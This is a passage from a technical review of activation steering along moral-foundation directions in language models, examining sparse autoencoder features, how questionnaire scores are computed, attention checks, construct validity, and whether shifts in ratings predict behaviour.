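| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 10 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 9 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (base) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

Some of the features are convincingly moral. One in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct activates on condemnations of bullying and coercion, and another on definitions of empathy and compassion. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, feature 44965 at layer 23 responds to graphic accounts of extreme suffering, including a passage about maggots eating rabbits alive. Yu and colleagues conclude that the autoencoders split each moral foundation into finer parts, such as physical suffering and emotional distress within care, or regulatory frameworks and definitions of hierarchical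 roles within authority.

The evidence for emotional distress is poor. Yu and colleagues cite feature 90260 at layer 19, but they list it as an authority feature about organizational management. Another feature at the same layer, which responds to traumatic tragedies and collective suffering, would fit better, so they may have given the wrong number. Two feature numbers also appear at the same layers in both Llama models' lists. The two autoencoders come from different projects and number their features independently, so the repeated numbers are probably a copying error.

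Many of the other features seem to track a topic rather than a moral concern. The authority lists include features for mentions of the government, job titles containing "assistant" and official food-safety guidance. A care feature in Qwen2.5 responds to descriptions of low-calorie food. A text can mention a government without expressing respect for authority, so adding such a feature could make a model talk more about institutions without making it more deferential to them.

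No list contains a loyalty feature. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the size of their sample, which may have contained too few suitable passages. That is possible, but the same documents yielded 28 authority features across the four models, and teams, patriotism and betrayal are common subjects on the web. Loyalty was also the foundation that the dense vectors separated least well on Reddit, and its vector nearly coincided with the authority vector. Ranking features by similarity to the loyalty vector may therefore have returned features for institutions and roles. Yu and colleagues still steer along the ten features closest to the loyalty vector. If this raises loyalty scores, the features' labels would not show why.

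### Labels and effects

A label can accurately describe the texts that activate a feature and still be a bad guide to steering with it. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen demonstrated this with a feature in Qwen3-1.7B that was most active on disclaimers such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They asked the model eight questions about its identity, such as whether it was sentient, while adding the feature's decoder direction at several strengths, and collected 96 answers at each strength.

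| Steering strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Adding the direction made disclaimers much rarer, though they should have stayed frequent if the direction produced them. At +500 the model wrote like a contemplative philosopher and said in one answer that it was "deep in contemplation and introspection". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen argue that the label describes when the feature is normally active, and that pushing further along the direction produces something else.

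The Qwen result has a serious weakness, because the change of voice comes with a partial breakdown of the text. At +500, only 12 of the 96 answers had a normal variety of words and no repeated phrases, compared with 89 without steering. The standard check for broken text, which looks for very short answers and immediate repetition, flagged none of the 96 steered answers.

A feature in Gemma-2-2B labeled for disclaimers gives a cleaner example. Subtracting its direction at a strength of 200 reduced the share of answers with disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1% and raised the share written as "we" from 5.6% to 100%. Nearly 89% of these answers were intact. One could have predicted the drop in disclaimers from the label, but not the shift to "we".

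It is unclear how common such switches are. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 top-ranked features in Qwen and found no other coherent case, because the model's text had usually become incoherent by the time its style changed. They also steered more strongly than Yu and colleagues, applying a strength of 500 (about a third of the average activation length in Qwen's prompts) at every token. Yu and colleagues used at most a fifth of the average length and changed only the last token. A moral feature might therefore behave as its label suggests at lower strengths and differently at higher ones. Detecting such a change requires testing several strengths, because a test at one typical strength would miss it.

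### Rebuilding moral features in Qwen3-8B

Li and colleagues altered the features themselves. They first converted 251,514 judgements of everyday actions into scores on ten scales, one for the virtue and one for the vice of each foundation. An action's score is the strength of the judgement multiplied by the estimated consensus, both scaled to a maximum of 1. For example, causing other people to lose trust in you received half the maximum disapproval and three quarters of the maximum consensus, so it scores 0.375 on betrayal.

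In most of the 23 models that Li and colleagues examined, the average activations for a virtue and its opposing vice pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities often above 0.5 in the middle layers. They call this moral indifference. It doesn't contradict the separations that Yu and colleagues found, because those are between moral violations and breaches of convention. Texts about kindness and cruelty share a subject, and a model could represent that subject clearly while separating kindness from cruelty poorly.

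They then trained one autoencoder for each of the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B, with 65,536 features apiece. Unlike the general-purpose autoencoders of Yu and colleagues, these saw only the moral judgements, and each input was the average activation over a whole sentence. The rest of the procedure had three steps:

1. They selected features whose values correlated with a single moral scale, or with one virtue and its opposing vice. The threshold was a correlation of only 0.1, and between 0.2% and 1.7% of the features in a layer passed it.
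2. They froze the rest of the autoencoder and retrained the selected features so that their values matched the human scores, kept virtue and vice apart, and rose with the severity of the act.
3. While Qwen wrote its answers, they moved its activations at one layer a small way towards the autoencoder's reconstruction.

The third step moves the original activation h toward its reconstruction ĥ, using h′ = h + s(ĥ − h). With s = 0.1, the new activation h′ is 90% original and 10% reconstruction. No one chooses a moral foundation to increase, so this is closer to a general correction than to steering along care or loyalty.

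Li and colleagues tested the steered model on 1,000 adversarial prompts from Flames, a Chinese safety benchmark, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. The number of answers with the top safety score rose from 908 without steering to 953 in the best case. In direct comparisons, the steered model won more than 60% of the time at every layer and 75.4% at layer 11. In a pilot study, the text began to become incoherent when s was above 0.3.

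They take this as evidence that the model's weak moral representations cause its unsafe answers, but the comparison with an unmodified model can't establish that. Blending in any reconstruction changes the activations, so the natural control is to blend in one from an autoencoder whose features haven't been retrained. The improvement at all 36 layers also suggests a rather general effect. The autoencoders were trained on activations averaged over sentences, but the intervention applies them to the activations of single tokens, which they may reconstruct unreliably.

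### Why an autoencoder misdescribes a steering vector

Mayne and colleagues explain why passing a dense vector through an autoencoder to identify its sparse features gives misleading results. They built a dense vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, from 340 pairs of prompts for Gemma 2 2B, and passed it through a published autoencoder for the same layer.

The first reason is that an autoencoder learns from activations, and a steering vector is much smaller in magnitude than a normal activation, so the encoder's bias can outweigh it. Mayne and colleagues also encoded a vector of zeros and got similar values, which shows that almost all of the steering vector's apparent content came from the bias. The most active feature had a value of 95.04 for the corrigibility vector and 89.06 for the zeros, and the next most active had values of 36.34 and 35.94.

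Lengthening the vector doesn't solve the problem. Some components are present in activations whatever the text, and the encoder's biases compensate for them. Subtracting one average from another removes these components, just as it removed the third number in the example of betrayals and etiquette, so the biases compensate for something that is no longer there.

The second reason is that feature values can't be negative, but a steering vector should contain a negative amount of any feature that is more active on the negative prompts than on the positive ones. Of the features that were active on the corrigibility prompts, 51.2% were more active on the negative ones, and the autoencoder gives such features a value of zero. It can also give a positive value to a different feature that points in roughly the opposite direction. For example, one feature was strongly active only on the negative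 prompts, and its direction had a cosine similarity of −0.82 with that of a second feature, which was rarely active on either set. The steering vector points away from the first direction and therefore towards the second, so the autoencoder included the second feature in its decomposition of the corrigibility vector.

Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the activations for each set separately, then subtracting. In the small example, this gives values of (5, 3, 0, 2) for the betrayals and (0, 3, 0, 2) for the breaches of etiquette. The difference is 5 for the betrayal feature and zero for the others, which is the right description. The method also allows negative differences, but it needs two encodings for every pair of examples, and each adds reconstruction error.

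Yu and colleagues avoid the bias problem because they compare the dense vector only with decoder directions and never pass it through the encoder. The problem with negative amounts remains, because they keep only the ten features most similar to the dense vector. This excludes any feature that the vector points away from, however important it may be.

### Ten sparse features make one dense vector

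To steer along a foundation with sparse features, Yu and colleagues scale the ten selected decoder directions to length 1, add them up and scale the sum to length 1. They then add a multiple of the result to the activation, just as they do with a dense vector. The summed vector is the same for every text and has thousands of entries, generally all nonzero, so "sparse" describes only how they found the direction.

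How different is this composite from the dense vector that they used to select its parts? Let v be the dense vector, and suppose that the ten directions are perpendicular to one another and that each has a cosine similarity of c with v. Their sum has length √10, or about 3.16, and its product with v is 10c. The cosine similarity between the composite and v is then:

10c / √10 = c√10

If c is 0.1, the result is about 0.32, and if c is 0.2, it is about 0.63. Ten features that each barely resemble the dense vector can therefore sum to a direction that resembles it considerably. This happens because their small components along v add up, while their other components point in different directions.

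Overlap between the features weakens this effect. If every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.3, the length of the sum rises to √37, or about 6.1. With c = 0.2, the composite's similarity to v then falls from 0.63 to 0.33. Feature splitting could produce such overlap, since the ten best matches may include several versions of one concept.

Selecting the directions closest to v would produce some similarity even if the directions were random. Among 131,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the ten closest to v would have an average cosine similarity to v of about 0.06, and their sum would have a similarity of about 0.2. Real decoder directions aren't random, so this is only a rough baseline, but it shows that a composite with a similarity of 0.32 would not be strong evidence that the autoencoder had isolated the parts of a moral concept.

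The squared similarity is the share of the composite's squared length that lies along the dense vector v. This share is 10% for a similarity of 0.32 and 40% for 0.63, so in both cases most of the composite's squared length is orthogonal to v. Yu and colleagues found that the composite usually moved questionnaire scores more than v did, which suggests that the orthogonal part causes much of the effect. That part might contain moral content that averaging had obscured, or other things that the ten features add to the activation, such as a general tendency to talk about institutions.

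We can't settle this from the labels of the individual features, because a sum of features may have effects that none of them has alone. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen combined three nearly perpendicular features in Qwen3-1.7B, for philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder at the cosmos. Subtracting any one of them at a strength of 500 left recipes and repair instructions intact. When all three were subtracted at that strength, the model kept the layout of a recipe but filled parts of it with meaningless codes. A strict detector flagged such codes in 7 of 72 answers.

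Three directions together also push the activations further than one, so they compared the result with random directions that distorted the activations equally. Only 6 of 2,400 answers produced with the random directions contained the codes. Five other sets of three features, matched for size and overlap, produced no codes in 360 answers, although they damaged the text in other ways. The combined push was about three times the largest relative strength that Yu and colleagues used, so the composites in Yu and colleagues' work may not have a similar effect. But the experiment shows that the effect of a composite has to be measured on the composite itself.

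Adding a fixed sum of decoder directions gives up the selectivity that distinguishes sparse features from a dense vector. Clamping would preserve more of it, because a researcher could raise a care feature only in passages where it is already active, or reduce it to zero without affecting texts where it is inactive.

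## How a shift in moral output is measured

To test whether steering made a model more loyal, researchers need an output that reflects loyalty and a rule for turning it into a number. A foundation-relevant output is any response they can score for the weight it gives to one foundation's concern, such as a rating of the statement "Everyone should defend their country, if called upon" or advice to an employee who is thinking of defying her manager. A vector could raise the rating without changing the advice, so the result of a steering experiment depends partly on which output the researchers score.

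### Questionnaires, vignettes, free text and probes

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire has two main versions. Andersen and Dichas used the older one, the MFQ-30, in Norwegian. In the first half, respondents rate how relevant various considerations are to their moral judgements. In the second, they rate how much they agree with a series of statements. Each foundation has three items in each half, rated from 1 to 6, so its total lies between 6 and 36.

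The revised MFQ-2, which *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) reprints in English, has 36 statements. Respondents rate how well each one describes them, from 1 ("Does not describe me at all") to 5. The questionnaire splits fairness into equality and proportionality (the idea that rewards should match merit). Yu and colleagues average the two into a single fairness score, so a vector that raised equality and lowered proportionality by the same amount would seem to have no effect on fairness.

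Researchers can use vignettes to measure how a model judges particular acts. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, had 21 models rate 116 of the Moral Foundations Vignettes from 0 ("Not at all wrong") to 4 ("Extremely wrong"). In one loyalty vignette, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. A representative sample of Americans had rated the same vignettes in 2015, which gave Kirgis a human baseline for each one. On average, the models judged violations of care and fairness more harshly than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. Kirgis also measured the moral vocabulary in the comments that models wrote to justify their ratings. xAI's models used fewer words about care and fairness than models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which was consistent with their ratings.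 But the models wrote each comment after the rating in the same answer, so this consistency is weak evidence of how they would respond in other contexts.

Yu and colleagues built their vectors from vignettes of this kind. They chose the MFQ-2 as a more independent test of the effects, because a shift measured on vignettes might have come from the shared format.

*PersonaManifold* (2026) replaces rating scales with a choice between actions in everyday situations. In one example, a neighbour's teenage son plays loud music late at night for the third time in a week. Asking him politely to turn it down counts as care, complaining to the landlord as authority, leaving an anonymous note as fairness and putting in earplugs as "loyalty/tolerance". Choosing an action is closer to a real decision than giving a rating is, but few people would see putting in earplugs as loyalty. The format is also a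 poor way to measure spill-over, because choosing one option excludes the others, so one foundation can rise only if another falls.

Free-text answers are closest to what users read. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) asked models for advice on realistic dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's underperformance to a manager. OpenAI's GPT-4o then judged whether the advice favoured the action that affirms a given moral foundation. Advice not to oppose a person in authority, for instance, scored high on authority. A judge model can make mistakes, and steering might make some of them more likely. For example, a judge that relies on vocabulary might wrongly give a high authority score to an answer that speaks at length about respect but recommends defiance.

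Probes measure a model's activations instead of its answers. Researchers can check how far an activation lies along the loyalty vector, as Yu and colleagues did with Reddit posts. After steering, this test is circular at the steered layer, because adding αv moves the activation by exactly α along v, whatever the model answers. At later layers, a probe can show whether the shift persists.

| Instrument | What researchers score | What a shift can show | What it leaves open |
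|---|---|---|---|
| MFQ-30 and MFQ-2 | Ratings of general statements | The model endorses a principle more or less | Whether it applies the principle to a case |
| Rated vignettes | Ratings of how wrong an act is | Its verdicts on particular acts change | What it would advise or do |
| Forced choice | The action selected | A different concern wins | Whether each foundation rose or fell on its own |
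| Free text with a judge model | Advice or argument | The text that users read changes | Conduct beyond giving advice |
| Activation probe | Position along a direction | The internal change persists | Whether any output changes |

### Expected ratings

Yu and colleagues don't let the model write an answer to the questionnaire. They score each item by its expected rating, which they compute from the probabilities of the option digits alone:

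S = 1·p(1) + 2·p(2) + 3·p(3) + 4·p(4) + 5·p(5)

Suppose that steering changes a model's probabilities for one loyalty item as follows:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 3.70 |
| After steering | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 4.02 |

The score rises by 0.32, but a model that always gives its most likely answer would say 4 both times. If it sampled answers from these probabilities, it would answer 5 in 35% of cases instead of 25%, and a user would notice the difference only after asking many times.

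The method is sensitive and has no sampling noise, since one pass through the model gives the exact score. It also produces a score for a model that would never have answered with a digit, because the formula uses only the probabilities of the option digits relative to one another. Their combined probability could be 98% or 2% without changing the score, although at 2% the model would almost certainly have written something else. Andersen and Dichas found this with two Norwegian models, NorMistral-7B and NorMistral-11B-Thinking, which wrote short passages of prose when asked for a number.

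Small details of the prompt can also change which digit the model favours. NorMistral-7B almost always favoured "1" until Andersen and Dichas added "Svar:" ("Answer:") to the end of the prompt. When they then compared four such endings, the foundations ranked in roughly the same order but their totals changed, so scores from studies with different prompts aren't directly comparable.

Jung and colleagues read the digit from the model's written answer instead, citing evidence that written answers are more reliable than first-token probabilities in multiple-choice tasks. They repeated each test five times to allow for randomness. A steering study could report both measures, since the expected rating detects small shifts and the written answer shows whether those shifts change what the user sees.

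An expected rating can also rise because the model has become less certain. Equal probabilities for all five options give a score of 3, so damage that evens out the probabilities moves any score toward 3. On the MFQ-30, equal probabilities for the six options give 3.5 per item and a total of 21 for every foundation. The Norwegian respondents averaged 21.6 on loyalty, 22.0 on authority and 20.0 on sanctity, so a model can come close to these averages without distinguishing between the items.

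### Attention checks and reversed scales

Andersen and Dichas encountered this problem when they gave the MFQ-30 to six open-weight models and compared the results with those of the 1,282 Norwegian respondents. Some models had near-human averages although their answers barely depended on the items. To catch inattentive people, the questionnaire includes one control item that an attentive respondent should rate low and one that they should rate high. Andersen and Dichas counted a pass if the first rating was 3 or below and the second 4 or above. Under this rule, 92.2% of the human respondents passed, and a model had to pass at least as often.

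Gemma 4-E4B-it, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B passed. The two NorMistral models and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct failed, scoring at most 37.2% in every version of the test, where picking digits at random would score 25%. No model scored between 37.2% and 93.8%, so the exact threshold hardly affects which models pass.

All three failing models had averages near the human ones. Andersen and Dichas attribute this to flat or middling answers, which fits the arithmetic above. They report that Qwen2.5-1.5B typically answered "5" whatever the item and call this the midpoint of the scale, but the midpoint is 3.5. Six answers of 5 would total 30, more than the human average for any foundation, so the model's near-human totals must come from the probabilities it gave to lower digits.

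Qwen2.5-1.5B also ranked the foundations almost identically under all four prompt endings. A stable profile therefore does not prove that a model is responding to what the items mean.

The second check reverses the scale, so that 1 means "extremely relevant" and 6 means "not relevant". The researchers convert the answers back before scoring, so a model that responds to the meaning of the labels should get the same score. Gemma and Qwen3-14B passed the attention check in both directions. Qwen3-8B's pass rate fell from 99% to about 30%, which Andersen and Dichas attribute to the model responding to the position of the digits rather than the meaning of the labels. This is probably only part of the explanation. If Qwen3-8B had kept choosing the same digits regardless of the labels, it would almost never have passed the reversed version. A 30% pass rate is much closer to random choice, so the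 reversed scale seems to have disrupted its answers.

Reversing the scale is especially useful in steering experiments. Suppose a vector makes high digits more likely without affecting endorsement of loyalty. It might raise the loyalty score by 0.32 on the normal scale, but it would then lower the converted score by 0.32 on the reversed scale, and the average would show no effect. A real increase in endorsement of loyalty should raise both scores. Gao and colleagues found a similar problem with answer letters, which some steering vectors move more than the intended meaning.

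Jung and colleagues checked 17 models for this sensitivity, using the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and tests of sexism and racism. In most models, rephrasing the items changed the answers no more than it did for 150 human participants. Replacing a colon with a question mark at the end of the prompt left at least three quarters of the answers unchanged in most models. Reversing the order of the options changed many more answers. Llama 3.1 8B kept only 28% of its answers on the racism test, and Qwen2.5 7B kept 19% on the sexism test. Both also did poorly on the moral questionnaire. Yu and colleagues steered these two models, so shifts in the models' ratings would be more convincing if they also appeared on a reversed scale.

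Other changes to the prompt also affect the results. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) gave the same models the questionnaire in six languages and obtained different profiles. Hindi prompts raised sanctity relative to the other foundations. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes GPT models whose choices in moral dilemmas were as sensitive to punctuation as to ethical principles. A steering experiment can hold the language and wording fixed, but its result may then apply only to that wording.

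### Distance from the human profile

Andersen and Dichas also wanted a single number for how closely a model's five scores resembled those of the Norwegian respondents. They used the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a profile is, given how human scores vary together:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the model's list of five scores, μ is the list of human averages, and Σ is a table of how much each foundation varies and how strongly each pair varies together.

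Scores for the care and fairness foundations correlate at 0.61, so a profile one standard deviation above average on both is fairly ordinary. Its squared Mahalanobis distance from the average, d², is 2/(1 + 0.61), or about 1.2, on these two foundations. A profile one standard deviation above average on care and one below on fairness is much rarer, with a d² of 2/(1 − 0.61), or about 5.1. The straight-line distance, measured in standard deviations, is the same for both profiles.

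| Model | Normal scale | Reversed scale | Average of the two profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4-E4B-it | 5.42 | 2.80 | 3.65 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.98 | 4.42 | 6.26 |

Lower values are closer to the human average. Reversing the scale roughly halves both distances, even though the questions are the same. Andersen and Dichas could not tell which direction gave the truer profile, so they averaged the two. Averaging would remove a bias towards certain digits only if the bias were equally strong in both directions.

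The average d² across all the people in a sample is almost exactly the number of scores per person, which is five here, so the typical Norwegian respondent is about as far from the average profile as the two models are. The models differ from that profile in different directions. Gemma scores about six points above the human average on both care and fairness, while Qwen3-14B scores 26.7 on sanctity, against a human average of 20.0.

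Flat answers can also make the distance misleadingly small. A model with a total of 21 on every foundation would have a d² of about 3.8, calculated from the published averages, standard deviations and correlations. This is lower than Qwen3-14B's distance in either direction, even though such a model would have ignored the content of every item. Steering can have the same effect. Subtracting the loyalty vector flattened Gemma's profile and reduced its d² from 5.42 to 1.87. A smaller distance is evidence of a more human profile only if the model still passes the attention check and distinguishes between the foundations.

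### The construct-validity objection

A questionnaire may not measure a moral trait in a model at all. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, argue that a questionnaire is valid only if the trait exists and differences in the trait cause differences in the answers. A model will answer almost any item, and researchers can always average the answers, but the average may not correspond to anything in the model.

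One study used factor analysis, which looks for groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. If several items measure extraversion, for example, people who agree with one will tend to agree with the others. The study compared the answers 365 people gave to two personality questionnaires with about 400 sets of answers from each of three GPT models. The human answers to the first questionnaire largely formed the expected groups. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the groups were mostly arbitrary, and the largest consisted almost entirely of items where agreeing indicates less of the trait. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, which made the analysis impossible.

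GPT-3.5 scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty, but its cruelty scores correlated positively with its scores for honesty and humility (0.40), whereas in people the correlation was negative (−0.33). Average scores alone would therefore have been misleading, because they might have suggested that the model was dangerous.

An important weakness of the experiment is that all the variation within each GPT model came from random sampling of its answers, at different settings for randomness. If one person answered a questionnaire 400 times, the small differences between attempts wouldn't reveal the structure of personality either, even if their character were stable. Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires treating a model as a population rather than an individual. They also tested only personality questionnaires and only models from one company.

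Comparing many models avoids this weakness. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models. A single component accounted for 47.1% of the differences between models in their questionnaire scores. Models at one end were more likely to endorse statements about feelings, bodily sensations and inner life, and less likely to give socially desirable answers. Scores on this component varied widely even within one company. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42, while GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.34, the lowest of all the models. Human ratings of what the items meant explained only 22.1% of the variation in how strongly items were tied to the component.

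Scores can differ consistently between models and still reflect a general way of responding instead of the trait in the questionnaire's name. The MFQ-2 seems vulnerable to this problem because some of its items ask about feelings. A model might give a low rating to "It upsets me when people have no loyalty to their country" because it denies being upset by anything. A vector that made the model more willing to speak as a person would then raise its loyalty score without changing its view of loyalty.

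Some correlations between scores match the theory, but they give the questionnaire only modest support, because a general response tendency of the kind Plisiecki and colleagues found could produce some of them. Kirgis found that models which scored high on one binding foundation tended to score high on the others, as people do, and he takes this as partial support for using the theory with models. However, care and fairness didn't correlate strongly, and care correlated with sanctity and authority, which the theory doesn't predict. Jung and colleagues also found some expected relationships between tests, such as a correlation of 0.43 between authority and benevolent sexism, a protective but condescending attitude to women.

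A better reply is that steering research compares a model with itself. If Gemma consistently favors high digits or tends to avoid claiming feelings, that tendency affects the scores both before and after steering, so subtracting one from the other largely removes its effect. The reply fails when the vector changes the tendency, and even a short prompt can change it. When Andersen and Dichas told Qwen3-8B to answer as an ordinary Norwegian survey respondent, its pass rate on the reversed scale rose from about 30% to about 98%. They regard this as a case of a cognitive phantom, since the questionnaire measured something stable in that model only once it was playing a respondent.

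Researchers can test whether a vector acts on loyalty or just makes the model more agreeable by also scoring the other moral foundations. A vector that makes the model more agreeable should raise all five scores, while one that acts on loyalty should raise the loyalty score most. Researchers could also include statements with no moral content and items that count against loyalty. A loyalty vector should lower agreement with the 
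latter. These tests don't require researchers to claim that the model has a loyalty trait. They can use "loyalty score" to mean only the model's answers to the loyalty items, but then they need separate evidence that the vector changes anything else.

### Ratings, advice and conduct

Few studies compare models' questionnaire ratings with their open-ended answers, and the results are discouraging. For each moral foundation, Jung and colleagues ranked 16 models by questionnaire score and by how strongly their advice affirmed that foundation. The correlations between the two rankings were negative or weakly positive, so a model with a high authority score didn't reliably give more deferential advice. One possible reason is that direct questions about sensitive opinions trigger safety training that ordinary requests do not.

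With only 16 models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be unlikely to arise by chance, so the study can't rule out a moderate link. It also compares different models, and a steering vector might raise both the authority score and the deference of the advice within one model even if the two aren't correlated across models. Testing this would require giving the steered model both tasks.

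Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, came closer to such a test, though they studied personality instead of morality and used prompts instead of vectors. They first compared the questionnaire answers of 12 instruction-tuned models with their behaviour in tasks on risk-taking, bias, honesty and sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user's opinion. Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction that research on people predicts, compared with 50% expected by chance. The figure for the largest Qwen model was 82%, so questionnaire answers may match behaviour better in some large models.

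Telling the models to adopt an agreeable personality sharply raised their self-reported agreeableness, with an estimated effect of 3.95, but the effect on sycophancy was 0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero. An intervention can evidently change how a model describes itself without changing what it does in a related task. Activation steering acts inside the network and may have broader effects than a prompt, but a shift in questionnaire ratings can't establish that.

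*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "response-behavior gap" for the difference between a model's answers and its behaviour as an agent, which can act through software tools. It describes a similar gap between people's stated principles and their actions. Professional ethicists, for instance, behave no better than their peers, according to most reports. But psychologists have spent decades checking which questionnaire scores predict which behaviour in people, and nobody has done comparable work for steered models.

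Yu and colleagues steer only during the single pass that produces the option probabilities, so the model never writes advice while steered, although they describe their readouts as behavioural. Their additional measures of Schwartz's human values and political ideology are also rating scales.

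## What it means for a shift to be predictable

Suppose a researcher adds a care vector to a model's activations and the care score rises by half a point. To call this shift predictable could mean any of five things:

1. The sign is right, so adding the vector raises the care score and subtracting it lowers the score.
2. The shift is proportional to the strength, so doubling the strength doubles the shift.
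3. The shift is confined to care and leaves the other foundations alone.
4. The shift carries over to inputs that played no part in building or tuning the vector.
5. Someone could forecast the size of the shift before steering at all.

A vector can meet some of these standards but not others. Andersen and Dichas's loyalty vector failed on sign, because subtracting it raised the loyalty score. Yu and colleagues' best evidence is on sign and proportionality, which they tested in all 14 models.

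### Seven strengths at every layer

For each foundation, Yu and colleagues steered at every layer with seven relative strengths: −0.20, −0.10, −0.05, 0, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20. To turn these into amounts they could add to an activation, they first ran 10,000 web documents through each model. At each layer, they averaged the lengths of the activations at the last token. If r̄ is that average length, then:

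α = ρ · r̄

Suppose the average activation length r̄ is 10, which is roughly what the published slopes imply for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A relative strength ρ of 0.20 then means adding 2 times the unit vector (α = 2), and 0.05 means adding 0.5 times the unit vector. At a later layer with an average length of 40, a ρ of 0.20 would mean an α of 8. The average lengths come from web pages, so the true ratio differs somewhat from ρ if the activation at the end of a questionnaire prompt is longer or shorter than average.

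Each combination of layer and foundation gives seven changes in the MFQ-2 score, one of which is zero by definition. Yu and colleagues fitted a straight line to these changes. The slope k_α is the change in score per unit of α, and multiplying it by r̄ gives k_ρ, the change per unit of ρ. They also computed R², the share of the variation in the seven changes that the line accounts for. R² is 1 if all the points lie on the line.

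They then chose one layer for each foundation in each model. A layer qualified if its R² was at least 0.90, its p-value was at most 0.05 and its slope was positive. Among the qualifying layers, they took the one with the largest k_α.

Which layer has the largest slope can depend on the unit. Suppose one layer has r̄ = 10 and k_α = 0.24, and a later one has r̄ = 40 and k_α = 0.10. The first has the larger slope per unit of α, but its k_ρ is 2.4, against 4.0 for the second. Yu and colleagues use k_α to compare layers, because longer activations would otherwise favour the last layers almost automatically, and k_ρ to compare models.

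The p-value adds nothing to the filter. Yu and colleagues point out that with seven points, an R² of 0.90 already implies a p-value below 0.002. The usual interpretation of a p-value also assumes random noise around the line, but expected ratings involve no sampling, so any departure from the line comes from a curved response or numerical rounding.

### How far the scores moved

At least one layer qualified in 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation. The exceptions were care and authority in Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct. When Yu and colleagues read that model's answers from the option probabilities, it scored 26.5% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question. Guessing would give 25%, so these probabilities probably don't reflect what the model knows. Its moral ratings may not be meaningful either, even though its other three foundations each had a qualifying layer.

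Passing the filter is a poor guide to the size of the effect, since the slopes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct differ by a factor of almost six. The last column of the table below shows the slopes converted to points on the five-point scale, again assuming an average activation length of 10.

| Foundation | Slope per unit of α | Shift at ρ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.239 | 0.48 |
| Fairness | 0.191 | 0.38 |
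| Sanctity | 0.187 | 0.37 |
| Loyalty | 0.081 | 0.16 |
| Authority | 0.041 | 0.08 |

All five lines are nearly straight, but a shift of 0.08 would rarely change the answer that a user sees.

Instruction tuning lowered the slopes in the Qwen models and raised them in Llama and Mistral. In all four Qwen pairs, the base model's slope per unit of ρ was about two to four times the tuned model's. Tuning raised the slope from 0.41 to 1.42 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.13 to 2.62 in Mistral-7B. At the largest strength, Mistral's slopes correspond to shifts of about 0.03 points before tuning and 0.52 after. Despite its small shift, base Mistral counts as a success for all five foundations.

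Yu and colleagues interpret these changes as effects of tuning on steerability, and note that tuning also tended to make Llama and Mistral separate Reddit posts more sharply and Qwen less sharply. Part of the change could come from how certain the models are of their answers. Suppose steering adds a small amount β to the logit of "1", 2β to that of "2" and so on up to 5β. The expected rating then changes with β at a rate equal to the variance of the model's answer. For the undecided model in the earlier example, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.25, the variance is 1.21. For a model that gives 95% to "5" and 5% to "4", it is about 0.05. The same small β would therefore move the first model's rating about 25 times as far.

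If tuning made the Qwen models more certain, their slopes would fall even if the moral directions stayed the same. This explanation fits Llama and Mistral less well, since one might expect tuning to make those models more certain too. Reporting the shift in logits next to the shift in ratings would help separate a change in certainty from a change in the directions.

### Virtue and vice in free text

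Hu and colleagues had the steered Llama-3.1 model complete neutral openings in its own words, and OpenAI's GPT-5 classified each completion as virtuous, vicious or neutral. One opening was "When the elderly woman dropped her groceries". With a care coefficient of −2, the narrator in the model's completion was too busy to help. With +2, the narrator offered to carry the groceries to her car. Without steering, the narrator was too surprised to know what to do.

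Hu and colleagues report that virtuous completions exceeded 85% across foundations at +2 and fell below 20% at −2. Their detailed figures are less uniform:

| Foundation | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 20% | 48% | 65% | 88% | 92% |
| Fairness | 14% | 15% | 36% | 66% | 76% |
| Loyalty | 17% | 30% | 58% | 69% | 61% |
| Authority | 17% | 37% | 55% | 81% | 87% |
| Sanctity | 17% | 25% | 65% | 81% | 90% |

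Only care, authority and sanctity exceed 85% at +2. Fairness reaches 76% and loyalty 61%, and care at −2 is at 20%, not below it. Still, every foundation shifts in the intended direction, and the shifts are far larger than those on the questionnaire. They are also stronger evidence of a practical effect because they occur in text that a user would read.

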